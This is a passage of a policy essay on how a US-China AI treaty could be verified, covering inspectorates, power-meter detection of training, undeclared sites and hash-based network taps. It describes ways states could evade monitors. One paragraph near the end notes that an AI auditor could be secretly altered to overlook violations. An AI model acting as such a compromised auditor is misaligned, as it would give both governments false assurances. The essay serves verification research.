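TikTok's monitors would have worked for only one government, that of the United States, and watched a company inside the country that wanted to stay in the U.S. market. An AI treaty between the United States and China would need an intermediary that both governments trusted enough to let in. Each government would have the other inspected and be inspected itself, and either could withdraw.

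| | Security agreement | AI treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the monitor serves | One government, which can reject or dismiss it | Two governments with opposing interests |
| Whose territory it works on | That government's own | Each state's in turn |
| What the monitored party loses by refusing | Its deal, its licence or the whole market | The benefits of the treaty, and perhaps some trade through sanctions |
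| What the monitor must detect | Hidden code, leaked data and covert influence | Amounts of computing, at known and unknown sites |
| Who judges a breach | The government, with limited review by its courts | Each state for itself |

### Working for both sides

The draft TikTok agreement gave the third-party monitor a legal duty of loyalty to the American agencies. A treaty intermediary couldn't owe that kind of loyalty to both governments, because each would want it to search the other's data centres thoroughly and its own lightly. The intermediary would have to owe its duty to the treaty instead.

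Governments are more careful about what inspections they demand when they have to accept the same ones. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites to the Soviet Union. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that American policymakers later concluded they couldn't accept their own proposal.

Territory matters because the host government controls who and what enters the country. American agencies could have entered TikTok's American premises on a day's notice, but an intermediary's inspectors would need visas from the state they were inspecting, and their instruments would have to clear its customs.

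A state can also refuse monitoring and keep its data centres. Iran hasn't let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency* (Stockdale, 2025) covered the signing of the Iranian law that suspends inspectors' access until the sites' security is guaranteed. At the end of November 2026, Iran was still refusing access and wanted the strikes condemned, according to *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

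Russia had less to fear from inspectors than Iran did, but it too stopped cooperating. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START in 2023. The treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, still had three years to run.

If a state cheats, no authority stands above it as CFIUS stands above a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the IAEA checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so the same arrangement would do little against either. An intermediary's report would mainly help the other government decide whether to stay in the treaty.

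### A 29-day training run

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a treaty requires notice of any AI training run above 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. One declared site has 100,000 AI chips. Each can do 10^15 operations a second, and the run uses 40% of that capacity:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

The run crosses the limit in about 29 days. Even at 100% of capacity, the site would need more than 11 days, so an intermediary could work out the minimum time it had just by counting the chips. With a million chips at 40% of capacity, the run would cross the limit in less than three days.

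Many of the powers in American security agreements are too slow for this:

| Monitoring power | How soon it could work | Value against a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter outside the operator's control | Minutes to a day | Could reveal that training is under way |
| Network taps or records made by the chips | Probably hours or days | Could reveal what the chips are doing, once the technology is ready |
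| Inspection at 48 hours' notice, as in Google's cable agreement | A few days | Fast enough, if someone has a reason to ask for it |
| A visit every two weeks | Two weeks at most | Guarantees at least two visits during the run |
| Review within 30 days, as for TikTok's server updates | Up to 30 days | Could come a day late |
| Annual audit on a random date | Up to a year | About an 8% chance of falling during the run |
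| Visits at CFIUS's 2025 rate | Six years on average | About a 1% chance of falling during the run |
| Reading all the code at Oracle's estimated pace for TikTok | Three years | Far too slow |

A late audit could still find records of the training run, but by then the state would have the trained model. A whistleblower might report the run sooner than any inspector could, but might also never come forward. A state that refused access for as long as Iran has could finish 18 such runs one after another.

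The power meter looks the most promising. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which takes less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a site's electricity supply could detect this pattern. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs at a site whose operator claimed only to be running finished models for users. It needed five minutes of data from a meter taking two readings a second, and gave a false alarm 1% of the time.

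They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each training step. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, it also took 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. If the same held at full scale, an operator would need 56 to 106 days to produce a model that ordinarily takes 29 days to train, which would give the monitor much more time to detect the training.

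These results come from simulated power data, so the method still needs testing at a real data centre. Other computing jobs with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation or financial modelling. False alarms would be a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one, because each could look like an accusation against a rival state. At the daily test's false alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor watching 100 sites would raise one about every ten days.

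The meter would be much less useful at a site that openly trains models below the limit. An operator could declare two separate 20-day runs of about 7 × 10^25 operations each, even though the second continued training the model from the first. Together the runs would exceed the limit, but the power readings could be the same whether or not they were separate. To tell the difference, the intermediary could compare saved copies of the model from before and after the supposed break. It could also repeat a small part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, a method that Baker and colleagues discuss.

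A monitor can check compliance earlier if the notice rule requires the operator to declare a training run's planned size before starting. The monitor can then compare that declaration with the chips and power in use from the first day. If notice is due only when a run crosses the limit, a monitor that detects training on day two has found no breach and can only ask questions.

### Why computing may be easier to check than influence

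Monitors at TikTok would have had to judge employees' motives, but monitors under the treaty in the example would only have to determine how much computing a site has done. Chips draw power whatever their operator intends, and the number of chips limits how much work they can do.

This weakens the argument that monitoring needs a baseline of trust, at least for what the instruments can measure. In his U.S. Supreme Court declaration, David Newman, who made that argument for the Justice Department, contrasted TikTok's many kinds of risk with more limited ones, such as those involving "physical access to a tangible item or facility". The risks posed by a data centre full of chips are closer to the limited kind.

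An operator would also have to defeat several checks. Baker and colleagues describe six that are largely independent: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If an operator tampered with a power meter, an engineer could still reveal it, whereas TikTok's overseers often relied on the same Oracle records.

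The checks based on chips, taps and sensors need much more development, and Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade them until that work is done. Human inspectors could fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, including physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

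However, a measurable limit may still be the wrong one. A developer might build a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations and comply fully with the treaty. Baker and colleagues separate the question of whether a state kept a technical rule from the question of whether the rule deals with the danger.

### The secrets inside a data centre

The more access inspectors have, the more secrets they can steal. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or out-arm its rival. If any inspection intrusive enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, the two sides can't make a deal.

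In their account, how serious this problem is depends partly on what other secrets are kept at the site. A large AI data centre could have many. Model weights are the most obvious, because a thief who copied them would have much of what the developer spent months of computing to produce. Inspectors might also learn about training methods, customers' data or military projects, and a plan of the power and cooling systems would help a saboteur.

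Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without requiring inspections, because spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction for years. They couldn't agree to limit air forces, because a civilian aircraft factory could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have checked. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but the work inside it can change as quickly as an aircraft factory's.

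The United States and the Soviet Union got around this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both governments signed after coming to see the inspections as fairly safe.

A power meter could play a similar role at a data centre. If it sent two 2-byte readings a second, it would transmit about 350,000 bytes a day. Sending a model with a trillion one-byte weights over that connection would take nearly 8,000 years. A network tap that copied traffic between chips would give the monitor much more information about the training run, but it might also capture the model.

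Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle solve the problem by reporting only on compliance. But both governments have to believe that it will report cheating and that the other's spies won't infiltrate it. China would have much the same reason to distrust an American company inspecting Chinese data centres as the US had to distrust ByteDance: the company's home government might secretly order it to help. The US would presumably object to a Chinese institute too.

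### UNSCOM: an inspectorate used for spying

The best-known example is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could visit declared and undeclared sites without notice. Iraq accepted this only under threat of force. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, drew lessons from the experience in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*.

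UNSCOM uncovered much of Iraq's banned weapons programme, according to the Washington Institute. Governments helped it a lot, lending it experts and equipment. At its request, the United States supplied aerial photographs and installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted material relevant to weapons and kept other material for themselves. In January 1999, newspapers reported that information gained through this work had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq the previous month.

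The Clinton administration answered that UN resolutions called for governments to share intelligence with UNSCOM, and that Iraq had caused the problem itself by using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its regime. This defence has some merit, because anyone listening for hidden weapons would also have heard about Saddam Hussein's security. But that overlap also shows why Iraq could regard even an honest search for weapons as a threat.

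Another operation was harder to defend. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The Washington Post later reported that they had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM didn't know about the interception, and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that the Post described the technicians as intelligence operatives. The Post relied on unnamed officials, and the White House refused to comment directly on the antennas, though a spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

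Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998, months before these reports, so the reports didn't cause the ban. But fear of spying had shaped Iraq's behaviour for years. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discussed whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive places, such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him.

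Baker and colleagues note that an AI treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule risks repeating the mistake made over Iraq, which had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the lack of convincing inspections contributed to the 2003 war.

Without such a rule, though, a cheating state could refuse inspectors entry for 29 days. A treaty could give a state that objects to a visit two or three days to offer other evidence, such as power readings or a search by inspectors from a different country. Its refusal would count as a breach only after that. This would protect some secrets without giving the state time to finish the run.

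After the scandal, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. France wanted a similar change, according to RFE/RL. Such a change would have made it harder to place intelligence officers on the team, but UN employees might still have missed an antenna inside a box. For an AI treaty, both governments would need to take apart some of the monitoring devices, choose at random which of the rest to install, and limit what each device could transmit.

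UNSCOM's experience may exaggerate the danger in one respect. The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq, which had no inspectors of its own in the United States. Under a treaty between equals, a government that used the monitor for spying would risk losing its ability to monitor its rival's data centres, though it might accept that risk to steal an advanced AI model.

Iran's current refusal shows how long such suspicions can last. Its stated reasons include security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

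### Undeclared sites

All the monitoring in the 29-day example depends on the intermediary knowing where the chips are. Security agreements rarely have this problem. CFIUS knew which company it was dealing with, and TikTok couldn't hide an app it wanted the public to use. But a state that wanted to break an AI treaty could run its declared sites honestly and train the forbidden model at an undeclared one.

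Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider finding hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail. They measure a site's computing power by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, which are roughly as fast as the chips in the example. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one test using satellite images, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of those.

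A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

Investigators can also search by tracing chip sales. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If a single state had all of those, it would have enough for ten sites like the one in the example. Tracking new chips from the factory would keep the number from growing but wouldn't find the ones already missing.

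The high limit in the example gives some protection. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, and intelligence agencies or whistleblowers could expose it in that time. A site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

That protection disappears if the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would have to fall, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing. One of the proposals they compare would already ban training above 10^24 operations. A site with 1,000 chips, small enough to pass for an ordinary commercial building, would cross that limit in 29 days.

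To deal with undeclared sites, an intermediary would need the right to visit them. It would probably have to rely on the rival state's intelligence agencies to suggest where to look. Some of those places would be military bases, and the inspected state would have good reason to wonder whether its rival was looking for chips or for something else.

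## Possible monitors for an international AI agreement

A treaty would have to say who visits those sites. Research on checking AI agreements mostly leaves this open. Baker and colleagues compare methods of checking without choosing an organisation to use them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on whether states need an international institution. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) leaves the design of institutions to later work, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also set it aside.

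Engineers can reasonably work on the instruments first, since a power meter gives the same reading whoever owns it. But a government will act on the reading only if it trusts the people who installed the meter and reported the result. Those people could work for a commercial firm that both states approve, for the two states, working in pairs, or for an international or neutral inspectorate. The states could also rely mainly on jointly inspected equipment that releases only a yes or no answer. A treaty would probably combine several of these.

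### A commercial firm

Hiring a private firm would most closely follow the American security agreements. Under TikTok's draft agreement, the companies nominated the third-party monitor and the agencies could reject it. In a treaty, each government could propose ten firms and strike names from the other's list. They would probably strike all the American and Chinese firms, leaving only firms from other countries, though many large auditors and security companies earn money in both the United States and China.

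The two states could pay several years' fees into an escrow account in advance, as TikTok's draft agreement required for the source code inspector, so that neither could stop an investigation by withholding money. Deciding who can dismiss the firm is harder. If either state could do so alone, one that expected a bad report could dismiss the firm before it reported, but if both had to agree, a state that had bribed the firm could block its dismissal. A compromise might let either state dismiss the firm, but only after the firm has finished its open inquiries and a replacement has access to the sites.

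The firm's staff could work permanently at each declared data centre, with access to its chips, meters and operating records. That would avoid the long gaps between visits under many American agreements. The treaty could also bar the firm from selling cloud services, chips or software to AI developers in either country. This would separate the host from the inspector, which TikTok's plan did not do. But it would exclude many of the companies that understand large AI data centres best.

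Under a security agreement, the monitor can report to the government without showing the company what it wrote. A treaty monitor would have to send the same report to both governments, including the one it accuses, so it should get copies of the relevant records before reporting anything.

The firm would be most likely to fail through intimidation. If it earned $50 million a year from the treaty and $1 billion from other clients in the accused country, it would have an obvious reason to describe a violation as a paperwork error. The accused government could also detain its local staff. American monitors face a milder conflict when they depend on the company they monitor for fees, but the US government can at least overrule that company, whereas nobody could overrule both the US and Chinese governments.

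Private auditors could practise for an AI treaty by checking exported AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents such checks as a way to test methods that a later treaty could use. Remote video inspections are already fairly well established, as are walkthroughs in which the auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away.

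That work would give a firm useful experience, but China would be unlikely to accept a treaty monitor that had spent years enforcing American export controls against Chinese customers.

### Paired monitors from the two states

Argentina and Brazil have checked each other's nuclear plants for more than 30 years. When they started, neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, they created a common system of accounting for nuclear material in November 1990 and began reciprocal inspections. An agreement in July 1991 established the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

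According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, ABACC designates the inspectors, carries out the inspections and evaluates them. Inspectors from Brazil and Argentina inspect plants in each other's countries. They compare each operator's declaration of its nuclear material with what they count and measure. ABACC describes its system as covering all nuclear materials in all nuclear activities in both countries, which leaves little room for argument about which plants are included.

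The IAEA also checks Argentina and Brazil, under a four-party agreement that came into force in March 1994. Both countries kept their national nuclear authorities too (Dias 2024). A speaker quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Designing and Implementing Bilateral Inspections in Argentina and Brazil* counted four levels: the plant operator, the national authority, ABACC and the IAEA. The speaker said the arrangement was complicated because it had many interfaces, "but it works".

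ABACC and the IAEA coordinate to avoid duplicating work but reach their own conclusions, according to Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons and energy laboratory. If Argentina and Brazil agreed to overlook something, they would still have to hide it from the IAEA.

Sandia lists the growth of trust between Argentina and Brazil as a lesson of the system, but some of that trust existed before the system did. Physics Today traces the cooperation to a 1980 agreement between two military presidents, which led to informal meetings of technical experts. After both countries returned to elected government, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney got on well and made a joint declaration in 1985 on the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The United States and China would be starting from a much worse position. ABACC's record is good evidence that two states can run joint inspections for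 decades, but not that they would catch a determined cheat, since there is no well-known case of ABACC catching either country diverting material.

Under an AI treaty between the United States and China, each government could appoint half of the monitors and reject individual monitors chosen by the other. One monitor from each country would work together at each large data centre. They could put two locks on the cabinet that holds the power meter and each keep one key, so that neither could open it alone.

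Baker and colleagues describe a similar division of control for a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that checks a state's declarations about its AI work. The checking state would supply, guard and operate the machines to protect the integrity of the test. The inspected state would control the space around them to protect its secrets. It could block radio signals, limit what the computers send out, and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device.

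Opening equipment should require both monitors, but each should be free to report alone to both governments. If a report needed both signatures, the inspected state's monitor could block every accusation. The monitors should keep a shared log of what they saw and anything they were unable to open, so that a refusal to turn a key would itself be evidence.

Each side would have a monitor on site who openly worked for it. American security agreements, by contrast, include safeguards to keep a monitor from owing loyalty to the company that pays it. The inspected state would have to assume that the other side's monitor might be a spy, and would probably restrict where that person could go.

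Keeping one pair of monitors on duty at a site around the clock would take about five pairs, since a week has 168 hours and each monitor would work 40-hour weeks with some leave. A hundred sites would need about 1,000 monitors, far more than the few dozen people at Britain's Huawei centre. The arrangement would also get more complicated if other countries joined, because the number of pairs of inspecting partners would rise from one with two states to 45 with ten.

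### An international or neutral inspectorate

If many states joined, they would probably want a common inspectorate. Baker and colleagues think an inspected state would more easily trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a common inspectorate might take longer to set up, and it would lack the intelligence services of a major state. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, which might combine some of the benefits of national and common inspectorates.

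Member states would appoint the director and the governing board. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that such institutions try to balance power according to geography and geopolitical importance. For AI, the paper raises the possibility of permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading countries. The United States and China would probably insist on something like this. The treaty could let them choose the director and approve the budget, but it shouldn't let either stop an inspection of its own territory.

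*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers published in November 2025, would give a technical body unusually strong powers. The body would continuously check how declared sites use their chips. If it couldn't be sufficiently sure that a site was avoiding prohibited work, the operator would have to switch off the hardware, and its continued shutdown would be verified by inspectors or other approved methods. Sites that matter to national security could have different checks.

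Under this rule, the inspectors wouldn't need to prove a violation before the chips stopped. Under TikTok's draft, by contrast, the agencies could order a stop only after certain listed violations. The stricter rule suits fast training runs, because a state couldn't finish one while arguing about evidence. But it gives the inspectorate a great deal of power over a country's economy. A state might refuse to join, or ask for so many national security exceptions that the inspectorate would have little power in practice.

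*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections of data centres, chip factories and storage sites as deployable today, though they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. Brundage and colleagues considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

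The IAEA is the usual model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods could apply to AI. Some have fairly obvious equivalents: inspectors could count chips much as they count containers of uranium, put cameras on them, and look for new buildings in satellite images. Environmental sampling is harder to copy, because a finished training run leaves no residue in the building comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors can find on a swab years later. AI inspectors would therefore depend much more on records made at the time.

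Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which an international body itself examines a site, from indirect verification, in which it checks whether a national regulator examines sites properly. States could also send experts to review one another's systems, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, do. The inspected state would probably prefer indirect checks because they keep foreigners away from its secrets. The other state would get less reliable information, especially if the regulator worked for a government that wanted to cheat.

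An inspectorate that did its own checks would separate the host from the inspector and could station inspectors at the largest sites. It would still depend on others for much of its information, as American monitors do. National intelligence agencies would supply most of its tips about undeclared sites, and a government can select tips to embarrass a rival. The board might also withhold an awkward finding, which would be harder if the inspectors sent their factual report to every member at the same time as the board.

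### Equipment that gives a yes or no answer

Nuclear weapons experts have worked for decades on a way to check a secret object without seeing it. An inspector could measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a warhead, but a detailed measurement might reveal how the warhead is built. An information barrier keeps the measurement hidden by putting the detector and a computer inside a closed box. The computer compares the reading with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

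The host needs to know that the monitoring device doesn't record secrets, and the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged it to falsely report compliance. If either side takes the device away to examine it privately, the other has a new reason to distrust it.

Shared equipment in ordinary nuclear plants raises a milder form of this problem. An IAEA presentation on such "joint-use" equipment notes that it can make inspections less burdensome for the plant and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. It also lists reasons for caution:

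- People may doubt the independence of the IAEA's conclusions.
- The IAEA may find it hard to ensure that the data is genuine.
- Operators or governments may find the checks easier to defeat if they know exactly how the equipment performs or can see its data directly.
- The extra protection needed to authenticate the data may cost more than separate equipment would.

ABACC and the IAEA have shared equipment at several plants. *Safeguards in Latin American Countries* (Peixoto, 2008) lists cameras at Brazil's Aramar enrichment plant and an unattended monitoring system at Argentina's Embalse nuclear power station. The two agencies authenticated the data so that each could draw its own conclusion. This is encouraging, but both agencies were inspectors with no obvious reason to deceive each other, whereas American and Chinese users of the same meter would have such a reason.

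#### From a data centre's wires to an answer

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that could do the first part of this job for AI. The device would sit on the connections between a data centre's computers and the outside world and calculate a hash of each piece of data that passes. The hash works as a fingerprint because even a slight change to the data produces a different hash.

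The other state would receive only the hashes, from which it couldn't practically recover the data. The inspected state would store the full data, and the checks would happen later:

1. The checking state picks some hashes at random.
2. The inspected state brings the matching data to a secure facility that both states trust.
3. Computers there recalculate the hashes. If they match, the data is what really passed through the wires.
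4. The computers repeat some of the declared work and run the agreed tests.
5. The facility releases the result and deletes the data.

Sampling can be surprisingly effective. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the checking state tests *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a state that falsified one record in a thousand. Suppose someone secretly sent out a model with a trillion one-byte weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection that was full all day. The model would make up about 0.1% of that day's traffic, so 3,200 checks on the day's records would have about a 95% chance of finding part of it. Spreading those checks over 29 days of traffic would reduce the chance to about 10%. The checking state would need to make 3,200 checks every day to keep the chance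 at about 95%.

The device also has to stop people from hiding data in places that the hashes don't cover. Internet traffic contains fields that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers, and a programmer could use them to smuggle out data a few digits at a time. The length of the gaps between messages could also carry a code. The device would rewrite those fields and change the timing. The two states would generate the replacement numbers together, using a procedure that prevents either state from choosing them.

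A piece of glass would split the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the inspected state could see exactly what the other side receives. Neither state would have to trust a processor that the other controls. This matters because no one can reliably prove that a finished chip contains no hidden circuits. Harack and colleagues note that fully examining an advanced chip would destroy it.

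The design makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the monitored wires, but it doesn't stop the work itself. Someone could still carry a disk out of the building, so the site would need guards and cameras. The device wouldn't rewrite the requests that users send to the model, so people could hide messages in them. The design would also do nothing about data centres that a state hadn't declared.

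#### The neutral data centre

The secure facility in step 2 could be what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data centre. Both states would inspect its hardware and control who and what goes in or out. It would probably be in a country that isn't closely aligned with either. There could also be several in different countries, so that no host could threaten to close the only one. Each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy the facility's memory if it feared an attack. The idea builds on earlier work, including Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which Baker and colleagues cite for both trusted clusters and repeating random segments of training.

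This design uses the best technical idea in TikTok's draft, letting the inspector build the software. Each state could read the checking software's source code and compile it, and the two could compare the results before installing it. They could also build the devices together and take some apart. If a manufacturer delivered 200 devices, five of them rigged, and inspectors dismantled 40 at random, they would have a 68% chance of finding at least one rigged device. If only one was rigged, the chance would be 20%, and one rigged device might be enough to steal something valuable.

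A yes-or-no answer protects secrets but leaves out the reason for the result. A "no" might mean that a state had trained a forbidden model, or only that the computers hadn't reproduced the original calculation exactly. The treaty would therefore need to set out a series of steps to follow a "no". Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moving to more intrusive checks, a temporary pause or partial penalties if necessary.

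Human assessors could look at the disputed data, but they would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest limiting each judgement to a single yes or no, which the assessors might signal with a flag visible from outside the building. In extreme cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations, and few qualified people seem likely to volunteer.

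Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of AI auditors, which could follow up odd results as a person would and then have their memory wiped. Writing in 2025, they were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have become much more capable since then, but both governments would still have to trust the same model. A state that had trained or secretly altered the model could make it overlook certain violations.

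This design shares a weakness with TikTok's plan: it relies on a single source of records, because every answer would depend on the same taps and the same facility. If someone compromised them, both states might keep receiving false assurances. Human monitors at the site and intelligence agencies outside it would provide a check that didn't depend on the equipment.

### What exists and what needs building

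The proposals differ a good deal in how close they are to working:

| Part of the system | Who would operate it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Either state or a third party | Possible now, but unproven against a government that actively deceives inspectors |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Either state or a third party | Could start quickly; Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear |
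| Confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data secret during a calculation | The owner of the chips, using code both sides have approved | On sale and tested in a pilot, but probably not secure against a major state |
| Taps that send hashes | Each state would rely on its own parts of the device | Cankaya and colleagues have a design and expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months |
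| Trusted cluster | The checking state runs the computers; the inspected state controls what leaves | Needs building, along with better tests for faked records |
| Neutral data centre | Both states together | Construction could begin now, but some security problems have no publicly known robust solution |

Confidential computing has had the most realistic trial. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect the code before running it on private data from more than one organisation, without showing one another the data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today.

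A treaty between major powers is a much harder case. The industry designed confidential computing for commercial customers, and Harack warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Outside customers also can't easily use confidential computing to check the main AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Nvidia documents the feature for its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI providers examined offers it through the interface customers use.

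Replacing existing chips would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate a cost of $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. Attaching separate devices to the chips looks more practical, though the most precise kind might require one per chip, or millions in total. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy some separate devices within several months of focused work, and that a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years.

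Little money has gone into developing these monitors so far. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware. Together, that is less than 1% of what TikTok says it spent on Project Texas, which covered a single app. The AI figures cover only part of the field, but they suggest that more money could still speed up development considerably. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will in their survey of the methods, and governments would need to show some of that will well before signing a treaty if they wanted the equipment to be ready.

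### Current government proposals

In the most prominent recent proposal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

On 30 November, the government named the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact" and set out four guardrails. One is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't say who the experts would be, who would appoint them or what access they would have. It mentions checks on developers but not on governments. A national agency could check a company's safety tests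 without being able to tell a rival state whether the agency's own government was hiding a data centre.

The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate for part of the work. Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It also gained experience of confidential testing in the pilot with Anthropic. But it belongs to the government of a close American ally, so China would probably not accept it as the inspector of Chinese data centres. It could more plausibly help design the tests and let both sides examine them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

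The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also published a brief on verifying claims about advanced AI, such as how developers trained a system and whether they tested it properly. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* presents such checks as a possible foundation for governance, but this falls well short of proposing an inspectorate with staff and a right of entry.

The standards Britain has promised would be a good place to start filling the gap. They could specify who chooses the independent experts, who pays them, and whether they may report a problem without the developer's permission. Governments could try those rules on a few willing companies before asking the United States and China to accept them for monitoring each other.
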